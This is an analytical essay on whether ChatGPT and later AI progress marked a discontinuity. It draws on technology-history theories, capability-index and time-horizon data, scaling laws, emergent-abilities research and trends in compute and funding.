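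The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, followed the same pattern. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft on AI Impacts' list for that route, from 1945, flew at 288 knots. The first missile able to make the crossing therefore had to beat the speed record by a wide margin. Grace notes that someone who had plotted the speed of rockets separately could have forecast this jump. A measure can therefore jump even when every component behind it improves steadily and predictably.

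Something similar may have happened with chatbots. If a program's answers are wrong or beside the point too often, people try it once and leave, and further improvements bring in few users. Once the answers are good enough to be worth the trouble, many people start using it at about the same time. This is a hypothesis, since no one has measured where that threshold lies, but it would explain how several years of gradual improvement could lead to a sudden rush of users.

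A threshold does not explain every case. Nuclear weapons drew on newly discovered physics, and the American government spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, to build the first ones. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, seems to have been so large mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship would be a good idea. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of around 400 years. If ship sizes were following a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years. The ship's owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. By many measures, no one built a larger ship for another forty years.

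Unlike ChatGPT, the ship was a sudden technical advance that attracted few customers. It also fits a pattern in Grace's data. Trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for the other trends. Builders can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing the rest, but this is harder to do with overall usefulness.

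Famous inventions did not reliably cause jumps either. Penicillin produced no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths, which were already falling steeply. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have caused a moderate jump in how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, but American cotton production rose along the same very steep path before and after it. For the printing press, the change in growth rate is clearer than any jump, as the time book production took to double fell from 104 years to 43. Grace found that such changes often come with jumps. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She warns that this was a quick look at the data. If the pattern holds, a jump is a sign that faster progress may follow.

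### An old technology in a new setting

In *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998), the business strategy scholar Daniel Levinthal argues that the critical event in technological change is speciation, when someone applies an existing technology to a new purpose. He borrows the term from biology, where it means the splitting of one species into two. The technology itself has hardly changed at that moment, so Levinthal doubts that the decisive event is usually a technological leap.

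The environment has changed. Users in the new setting want different things from the technology, so designs that nobody would have pursued in the old setting now succeed. The new setting may also have much more money in it. The technology can then develop quickly into a new form, which may spread to other uses. Sometimes the new form returns to compete with the older technology and drives it out, a process that economists call creative destruction. The change looks like a revolution to someone who sees only the end of this sequence, even though the device developed from its ancestors through a series of modest steps.

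Levinthal's case is wireless communication, from Heinrich Hertz's first experiments to the modern mobile phone. Maclauren, in *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*, gives dates for the early part:

| Year | Event | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Hertz sends and detects wireless signals | Laboratory physics |
| 1896 | Guglielmo Marconi receives a message over two miles | Telegraphy |
| 1907 | Lee De Forest applies for a patent on the triode | Components |
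| 1915 | The American telephone company AT&T sends speech from Virginia to the Eiffel Tower | Telephony |
| 1920 | Regular broadcasts reach modern vacuum-tube sets | Broadcasting |

Hertz needed only to show that electromagnetic waves existed, so a signal that crossed a room was enough. Marconi wanted to send messages, so distance mattered, and shipping lines and navies had reason to pay for it because no cable could reach a ship at sea. Early transmitters worked in bursts, which suited the dots and dashes of Morse code but not a voice. To transmit speech, engineers turned to continuous waves and to vacuum tubes such as the triode, which could amplify a weak signal. Broadcasters then used the same equipment to reach households.

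The case supports Levinthal's claim that the moves between settings mattered, but it also shows how hard it is to separate them from invention. The triode was a new device, and the speech transmission of 1915 and the radio sets of 1920 would not have worked as they did without it. Levinthal could plausibly reply that demand for better wireless led people to develop the triode, but we cannot tell from a single history whether they would have developed it without that demand. A new setting also did not always bring quick progress. The pioneers of radio wanted to send long-distance messages between two points, but their equipment was poorly suited to this and had to compete with the wired telegraph. Making such messages reliable took about thirty years and rather different techniques.

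ChatGPT fits the first part of the account well. OpenAI built it from existing methods, and the main technical addition was training on dialogue, but the setting changed much more. Researchers had judged language models largely by test scores, while the public judged the chatbot by whether it helped with a letter or homework.

The rest of Levinthal's account fits language models less well. It implies modest change before the move and rapid change after it, but language models had already grown enormously by 2020, when hardly anyone outside the field used them. OpenAI also trained its models to follow instructions before it opened them to the public, so the new setting could not have caused that part of the adaptation. The setting was not sufficient either, because Meta's BlenderBot entered it first and failed. Nor did the technology really split into two species, since ChatGPT shared its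 underlying model series with OpenAI's other products, and an improvement made for one could serve the others.

Levinthal's argument better explains why a small technical step had such large consequences than why the models were good by 2022.

### When the break is in the technology

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson, who study organisations, attribute sudden change to the technology itself. They argue that an industry goes through long periods of small improvements until a major innovation interrupts them. The effect depends on whether the innovation builds on existing firms' skills or makes those skills worthless. If it makes them worthless, new firms should enter the industry and old ones should leave. AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, a summary of their 1986 study, reports that data from airlines, cement and minicomputers supported their basic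 hypotheses. However, the airline industry had no innovation that made existing skills worthless, so the evidence for that half of the theory comes only from cement and minicomputers.

In 1990, Anderson and Tushman added a cycle to their account of technological discontinuities. After a discontinuity, rival designs compete in an "era of ferment" until most of the industry adopts one as its standard, called the dominant design. Small improvements follow until the next discontinuity. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* tested this model on cement, glass and minicomputers, using records that go back to 1888 for cement. Where patents played little part, a single standard generally emerged after each discontinuity. The original breakthrough never became the standard, and the standard performed worse than the best technology available at the time. Sales always peaked after the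 standard emerged.

If this cycle applies to language models, the transformer of 2017 is a better candidate for the technological discontinuity than the rush of users after 2022, when most people first noticed the change. ChatGPT looks more like a dominant design. It came years after the breakthrough, rivals soon adopted its chat format, and it was not obviously at the technical frontier, since Google's PaLM was already far larger than GPT-3.

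Anderson and Tushman found that most technical progress in their three industries took place during the eras of ferment, before a standard settled. But the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in 2024, well after the chat format had spread. Perhaps the format is a standard only for the product, and developers are still trying competing designs for the models behind it. If the dominant design can be chosen that freely, though, the theory can fit almost any sequence of events, and it is weak evidence for a break in 2017 unless someone fixes the definitions in advance.

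### When only the users jump

Use of a technology can also shift suddenly without a sudden change in the technology itself. Christoph Loch and Bernardo Huberman show how in *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion*. In their model, an old technology and a new one both improve in small steps, and each becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone does. People repeatedly choose between the two, but can judge their performance only roughly.

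A simplified version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose the new technology starts 5 points worse than the old one and gains 2 points on it every year. Either technology is worth up to 10 extra points to a user, in proportion to the share of people who use it. If g is the new technology's lead in quality and x the share of people who already use it, switching pays when

g + 10x > 10(1 − x), that is, when x > ½ − g/20

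The two are equally good after two and a half years, but nobody switches, because anyone who switched alone would lose the 10 points that come from using what everyone else uses. Switching alone becomes worthwhile only after seven and a half years, when the lead reaches 10 points. Each person who switches then makes switching more attractive for the next, so the whole population can change over quickly even though the lead has grown by a steady 2 points a year.

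Misjudgement can make the shift happen sooner. In year five, the new technology leads by 5 points and the tipping point, by the formula, is a quarter of the population. If that many people happen to overrate the new technology and try it at the same time, the rest have reason to follow. At the start, it would take three quarters of the population. Loch and Huberman find that a new technology can take over before it is as good as the old one if the system's resistance to switching is low, or long after it has caught up if resistance is high. A better technology may also fail to spread widely.

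This mechanism suits telephones and email better than it suits ChatGPT. People can get help with a letter from a chatbot even if nobody else uses one, and they did not have to give up their search engine to try it. Colleagues do share tips and recommendations, but that is closer to word of mouth than to a network in which each new member makes the product itself more useful. Loch and Huberman's result matters here mainly because it shows that behaviour can change suddenly without a sudden change in the technology people adopt.

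The shape of a technology's adoption curve does not help much in choosing among explanations for its spread. The economist Cabral notes that an S-shaped curve fits both theories in which people differ in how much they would gain from a technology and theories in which news of it spreads from person to person. He also shows that network effects can make adoption jump suddenly.

Sudden uptake shows that many people found a product worth their time at its price, and that they had not found its predecessors so. BlenderBot also had a chat window and failed, so something about ChatGPT itself probably mattered, perhaps better answers, a better manner or fewer embarrassing mistakes. But the number of users doesn't show how far ChatGPT was ahead of the existing trend, or whether it was ahead at all. Finding that out requires measuring earlier and later models on a common scale.

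A commenter on Sempere's survey considers searching for jumps in such measurements nearly useless. With enough hindsight, the commenter argues, almost anything looks continuous to the few specialists who were tracking the right number. The commenter would rather ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and for the way they make decisions. European ships improved gradually, but to the Aztecs the change looked sudden. By this standard, ChatGPT was sudden for most people outside AI research, even if the models had been improving at a steady pace. This standard is reasonable for judging how prepared a society was, but it cannot settle whether the technology departed from its earlier trend, because the same steady progress would count as sudden or gradual depending on whether people had followed it.

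## Capability measurements: jump, acceleration or steady trend

Almost no single test can be used to compare GPT-3.5 with a model of 2026, because leading models now get nearly full marks on many tests that were hard in 2022, and GPT-3.5 would score close to zero on many of today's. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses models that have taken several tests to link those tests on a common scale. That scale covers a wide enough range of capability that a jump would be visible.

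### One scale from many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that many models attempt. The method gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as the one for adoption, with capability in place of time. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different exams. The fit uses no release dates or information about computing power,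 so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves.

The scale has no natural unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore defines the unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) at 150.

Progress looks more sudden on some benchmarks than on others because their scores rise at very different rates as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The two are equally difficult, but to raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. If capability rises by 14 points a year, that takes less than a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML, so someone who watched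 only ARC-AGI might well report a breakthrough.

A single capability index cannot describe everything a model does. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The index still predicted most scores fairly well. The essay *General capability* makes a more basic objection, that there is no good vertical axis for plotting capability at all. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. This objection does not affect how the index ranks models, but it weakens any claim that progress became "twice as fast", because stretching one end of the scale could create or remove a bend in the trend line.

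### A steeper slope from 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two joined lines to the scores of models that set a new record on release. The best fit placed the join in April 2024. The slope rose there from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year on the paper's own scale, a factor of 1.95, just short of the team's chosen threshold of two. When they ran the procedure on synthetic data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. Taken alone, this result justifies little more than a closer look.

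The figures of 8 and 15 points a year come from a separate analysis by Epoch AI, which extended the index back to December 2021 and used 17 record-setting models. It put the break at 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after. Epoch AI resampled the data and estimated that the later slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one, and that the break came between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines scored better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity.

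April may be too early a date for the bend. That analysis gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 in May 2024, making the model a record-holder for that month. Epoch AI's newer table, with data from 1 September 2026, lists two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one from May that scores 127.2 and one from late September that scores 132.7. If the newer dates are right, the first analysis placed a gain of about four points in May, four months too early, and the bend belongs closer to the release of the first reasoning models.

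Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and developers train them to do this well by rewarding correct results. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and judged them by how well they predicted later data. On three of the measures, two separate lines fitted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several curves that steepen smoothly did nearly as well, so the data do not firmly distinguish a break from gradual acceleration.

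The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained models for much. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break. The three measures that accelerated lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can automatically check a model's answers and reward correct ones during training. Abilities that are harder to check may have improved at the old pace.

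The newer table brings the series close to the present. These are some of its records:

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
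| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Since September 2024, the record has risen fairly steadily by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that did not reason. The newer trend line reaches 165.3 when extended to 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI presented Astra as a new generation of intelligence, but its score was within a point of the trend. Lee's separate scores for Astra are 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher, at 167.

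A high score does not mean that a model can do a job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two then at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### The months around ChatGPT

If ChatGPT was a leap in capability, the model behind it should score well above its predecessors. Epoch AI has no index score for GPT-3, the most obvious comparison. It scores InstructGPT at 104.6 in January 2022 and GPT-3.5, which it dates to March of that year, at 118.6. The apparent gain of 14 points in seven weeks is very large but uncertain, because the plausible ranges overlap, running from 80 to 112 for InstructGPT and from 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5. Epoch AI also warns that all its scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

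InstructGPT was not the best model of its time either. The previous record was 110.0, set by Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG. GPT-3.5 raised it by a little under 9 points, about a year's progress at the rate Epoch AI fitted to this period. If the gain was real, it came eight months before ChatGPT opened to the public. GPT-3.5 also outscored PaLM, which reached 114.6. ChatGPT may therefore have been nearer the technical frontier than model sizes suggest.

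The next record was GPT-4, at 125.8 in March 2023. That was 7.2 points above GPT-3.5 a year earlier, a gain slightly below the fitted rate. ChatGPT launched between these two models, while the record was unchanged. The table has only one entry for GPT-3.5 in 2022, so it would not show any improvements OpenAI made to that series before the launch.

After GPT-4, the record score on the index barely moved for almost a year. Claude 3 Opus raised it by 0.8 points in February 2024, or by only 0.3 in the newer table. ChatGPT kept gaining American users during that time, though more slowly than in its first months. From late 2024, the record climbed at a rate of 14 points a year, while adoption in the United States grew at less than half its average pace of the first two years. If each gain in capability had quickly brought in users, adoption should have sped up when the scores did.

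GPT-4 arrived during the first rush but can't explain much of it, because OpenAI at first reserved the model for paying subscribers, a small minority of ChatGPT's users.

### How the baseline sets the size of a jump

The arrival of reasoning models is the best candidate for a jump in the index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record, at 130.0, until o1-preview scored 135.8 twelve weeks later. Measuring this step in years of progress, as AI Impacts does, requires deciding how fast progress was before it.

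One possible baseline starts with GPT-4. From there to Claude 3.5 Sonnet the record rose by 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. The step to o1-preview was then worth 1.9 years of progress, and 0.23 years had passed:

D = (135.8 − 130.0) / 3.0 − 0.23 = 1.7 years

At the longer baseline's rate of 8 points a year, the same step equals 0.7 years of progress, and the jump shrinks to about half a year.

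| Baseline | Earlier rate, points a year | Size of jump, years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| All records by non-reasoning models, 2023–2025 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Epoch AI's fit for December 2021 to April 2024 | 8 | 0.5 |

Using o1-mini, which came out on the same day and scored almost a point higher, would add between 0.1 and 0.3 years.

The first baseline probably exaggerates the jump. It begins at GPT-4, which was well ahead of its rivals, and includes the year of slow progress that followed, so the earlier trend looks almost flat. The third baseline includes the faster gains of 2022 but depends on the scores that Epoch AI trusts least. The choice of baseline changes the size of the jump by a factor of more than three, but even the largest estimate is far below the ten years in AI Impacts' rule, so the verdict is the same. Ten years of progress at 8 points a year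 would be 80 points, about twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

The change of slope has mattered more than the jump. If the trend for non-reasoning models had continued, the record in September 2026 would have been about 145. Astra scored about 20 points above that, a gain that would have taken more than three years at the older pace. Most of this lead built up gradually over the two years after o1-preview.

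### Time horizons and the end of the yardstick

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks the model completes. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. A one-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, not that the model works for an hour.

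Epoch AI's copy of METR's older results puts GPT-2 at about two seconds, GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. Since the horizon multiplies over time, its speed is usually expressed as a doubling time. Comparing pairs of models gives quite different answers:

| From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (November 2019) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.7 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 8.5 months |
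| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.3 months |

As on the index, progress was slow in the year or so after GPT-4 and fast from late 2024. The acceleration looks dramatic when the comparison starts in 2023 but milder when it starts in 2019, because progress up to GPT-4 was also fast. The individual measurements are rough. For example, the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than twenty.

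METR's fitted trends also vary because they are averages over different stretches of the same series. Its first report, in 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and raised the possibility of four months since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a revised set of tasks, gave about 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The period since 2024 is the shortest and includes the fewest models. A later correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which is equivalent to only about a month of progress at the fastest of these rates.

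METR's time-horizon series includes GPT-3, which the index lacks. GPT-3's horizon was about 9 seconds, a later version of GPT-3.5 reached 36 seconds, and GPT-4 reached 5.4 minutes. If that version of GPT-3.5 is a fair stand-in for the one from early 2022, the horizon doubled only twice in nearly two years and then about three times in the next year. At METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, about three doublings would take 22 months, so GPT-4 looks ten months early. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, though, the horizon doubled about five times in 33 months, close to the 36 months expected at the long-run pace. GPT-4 mostly made up for a slow period, and AI Impacts does not count catching up as a jump.

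Since early 2026, the horizon has been reaching the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Globaia, a data visualisation group, charts it up to about 17 hours in April 2026, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. To locate the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve is hardly different whether its true horizon is 20 hours or 100. The series therefore cannot show whether the trend has sped up or slowed down since early 2026.

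### A leap on one benchmark

The most striking recent case of a sudden gain is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026. It uses small abstract environments, like video games without instructions, in which a system has to work out what to do. The score depends on how efficiently the system learns. People can solve all the environments, but the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% by July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

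OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a much higher score of 99.9% and claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark. Both scores are for the same model on the same day, and the 37-percentage-point difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. As Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains, the higher score came from a proprietary "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers cannot access, and the lower one from the benchmark's neutral harness. Only the lower score is comparable with those of other models.

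Even 62.7% is far higher than one would expect from the index, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155 and Astra 166. If ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, an 11-point gain would raise a score of 0.5% to about 5%. A general improvement could explain the result only if the slope were two and a half times as steep. It might be that steep, since a score based on efficiency could rise quickly once a system has learned how to explore. Developers may also have trained their models on similar environments. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, instead called Astra's result "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance".

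The scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. The benchmark was six months old, so there is also no earlier trend to compare the leap with. But the index staying on its trend line is not a reason to dismiss the leap, because an average over dozens of benchmarks will hide a real break in one ability, just as it will hide a lack of progress in another. The ARC Prize organisers stress that closed puzzle environments do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, so a break in this ability may not matter much elsewhere.

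### Scaling laws

The index and the time horizon both track models that developers release. Between releases, a company may have spent more, found better data and changed its methods at the same time. Scaling experiments are more controlled because researchers train a family of models with the same design and vary only the size, the data or the computing power.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) measured how loss changed with the size of transformer models. Loss is a penalty that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. When neither data nor computing power was the bottleneck, loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters reduced loss by about 16%, whether the model was small or large, with no sudden drop at any size.

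Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that also includes D, the number of tokens in the training data:

L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that remains at any scale, because text is never fully predictable. The other two shrink as the model and its data grow. The team at Google's DeepMind used this work to argue that developers had been building models too large for their data. Their earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. They used roughly the same computing power to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.94. Chinchilla did better on most tests. It scores 111 on the index and Gopher scores 104, though both scores are from the uncertain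 early period. Evidently, a 3% difference in loss can accompany a large difference in what a model can do.

OpenAI used the same regularity to predict GPT-4's final loss in advance. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the prediction was accurate, though it was based on models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Measured by loss, GPT-4 therefore followed the trend set by smaller models.

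Progress over time can be uneven even when the scaling law is smooth, because developers must keep increasing the inputs. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power. Within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, ten times the computing power added about 0.39 units on their scale, compared with a gap of 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, although the estimates range from no reduction to fiftyfold. If spending stopped growing, measured capability would rise more slowly even if the scaling law still held.

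### Emergent abilities

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but users care about particular tasks. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same kind of leap at 68 billion, so the ability did not appear at the same size in every model family.

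If this is right, a smooth scaling law could produce sudden changes in what models do. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these leaps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a ten-token answer gets credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

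| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of an exact ten-token answer |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If an answer is ten tokens long and errors are independent, a model that improves from 60% to 80% accuracy per token has halved its errors but still gets only about 11% of answers exactly right. Halving its errors again, to reach 90% accuracy per token, raises that to 35%. A graph of exact answers would show a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, even though the errors per token had been shrinking steadily.

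Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the scoring method made GPT-3's arithmetic ability appear to jump as models grew. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens differed from the correct ones, performance improved smoothly with size. When they used many more questions, they found that even the smaller models, which had scored zero on a short test, were right slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two ways of scoring, exact match and a multiple-choice grade. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

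Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, defended the strict scores in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no more useful to them than any other wrong answer. This is a good reply if the question is when a model becomes useful. But it doesn't count against gradual progress inside the model, since both sides can agree that the errors shrank steadily while the number of correct answers jumped.

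The same arithmetic supports the idea that chatbots crossed a threshold of usefulness, since a letter or a piece of code often has to be right in many places at once before it saves anyone time. It also suggests why time horizons grow by multiples. If a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of finishing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so steady gains in reliability would look like very rapid growth when measured in hours. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, which makes the true relation less exact.

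Strict scoring does not explain every apparent jump in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by loss instead of size. On several tests of knowledge and mathematics, performance stayed near chance until loss fell below a certain level, then improved. The threshold remained on the tests they rescored with continuous measures. In their account, size matters only because it lowers loss, so a smaller model trained for longer can gain the same ability.

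Some apparent emergence may come from training on the kind of task being tested. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave every model the same extra training on the relevant kind of task before testing it. With more of this training, the gains from scale became smoother and more predictable. This gives some support to the suspicion that training on similar environments contributed to the jump on ARC-AGI-3.

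*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) identifies another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A model picks the right option only if it gives that option a higher probability than each wrong one, so a forecaster also has to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend altogether. Nobody in this debate disputes that loss improves smoothly, but performance on a given task may not.

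Chance can also affect whether progress looks sudden. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times on artificial tasks, changing only the random numbers that set up the training. At some sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that learned the task well and one that hardly learned it at all. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trained a single model at each size could see a sharp breakthrough or a fairly straight line, depending on luck. Companies seldom train their largest models more than once because each run costs so much, so a leap between two commercial models might reflect a lucky run.

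All these experiments plot ability against model size or loss, not time. A steep rise with size produces a sudden jump over time only if developers skip the sizes in between, as OpenAI did when it went straight from GPT-2 to the full GPT-3. If OpenAI had released the seven smaller versions of GPT-3 one after another, the public would have seen arithmetic improve over several releases.

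## Company records: whether mass use speeds up AI development

Scaling laws predict steady gains only while developers keep putting more computing power and data into each new model, which takes money. Since 2022, users may have been the source of that money, because they bring in revenue, and that revenue and the prospect of more attract investors. Developers spend the money on chips and staff, and the resulting models attract more users and can also do some of the research on their successors. If all of these steps happen, the rapid adoption of ChatGPT may have caused a later change in the technology, even if no technical leap caused the adoption itself.

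### Money from users and money from investors

Before ChatGPT, few members of the public paid for a language model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that AI companies' revenue has since grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic as a notable exception. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when Epoch AI made this estimate, so it depends largely on what they chose to disclose. Like ChatGPT's user count, this revenue has no earlier trend for comparison.

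User numbers are a poor guide to how much money developers receive, since so few of ChatGPT's users pay. Cunningham and colleagues also cite experiments in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots. The answers imply that the value to users is well above the companies' revenue, which means that much of this value doesn't fund research.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, developers fund their spending largely with money raised on investors' expectations rather than with current revenue. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, in what UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls the largest stock market debut in history. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI raised $20 billion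 in a private round.

A large audience probably helped persuade these investors that there would be a market. If so, mass use can affect development long before revenue from users pays for it, but the effect could reverse quickly if investors' expectations fell.

### Computing power followed an older trend

If the new money had changed the course of development, the computing power used to train models should have started to grow faster after 2022. Robi Rahman and David Owen of Epoch AI estimated in June 2024 that it had grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Even at the lower rate, training runs would have become about 17 million times larger between 2010 and 2022, before there was a mass market for chatbots. The estimate covers about a year and a half after ChatGPT's launch, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on models since 2024 are scarce. The pace may have changed since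 then, but the known data show continuous growth.

Mass use may still have mattered by keeping the old trend going. Fourfold growth is affordable when a training run is small, but each further step costs more unless chips become cheaper just as fast. A university or a company's research department could pay for the early steps but not the later ones. Without customers, or investors who expected them, the trend might plausibly have ended, though this cannot be established from the growth rates alone.

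The total computing power of AI chips has also grown quickly. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an Epoch AI estimate that it has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The estimate begins in 2022, so it cannot show whether growth changed that year. It also includes chips that answer users' questions, which cannot be used for training at the same time. When chips are scarce, heavy use can therefore slow research for a while.

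The size of the final training run also measures only part of a company's research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final runs, while the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A company could double its experiments without making its largest training run any bigger, so research could speed up even if the trend in training runs stayed steady.

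### How much of the work AI does

AI researchers use AI very differently than they did in 2022. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote all their own code while building the first Claude. Between 2023 and 2025 they copied short snippets from chatbots, and then they began to use agents, which are programs that can edit whole files on their own. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude wrote less than 5% of the company's code before the preview of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 80% in 2026.

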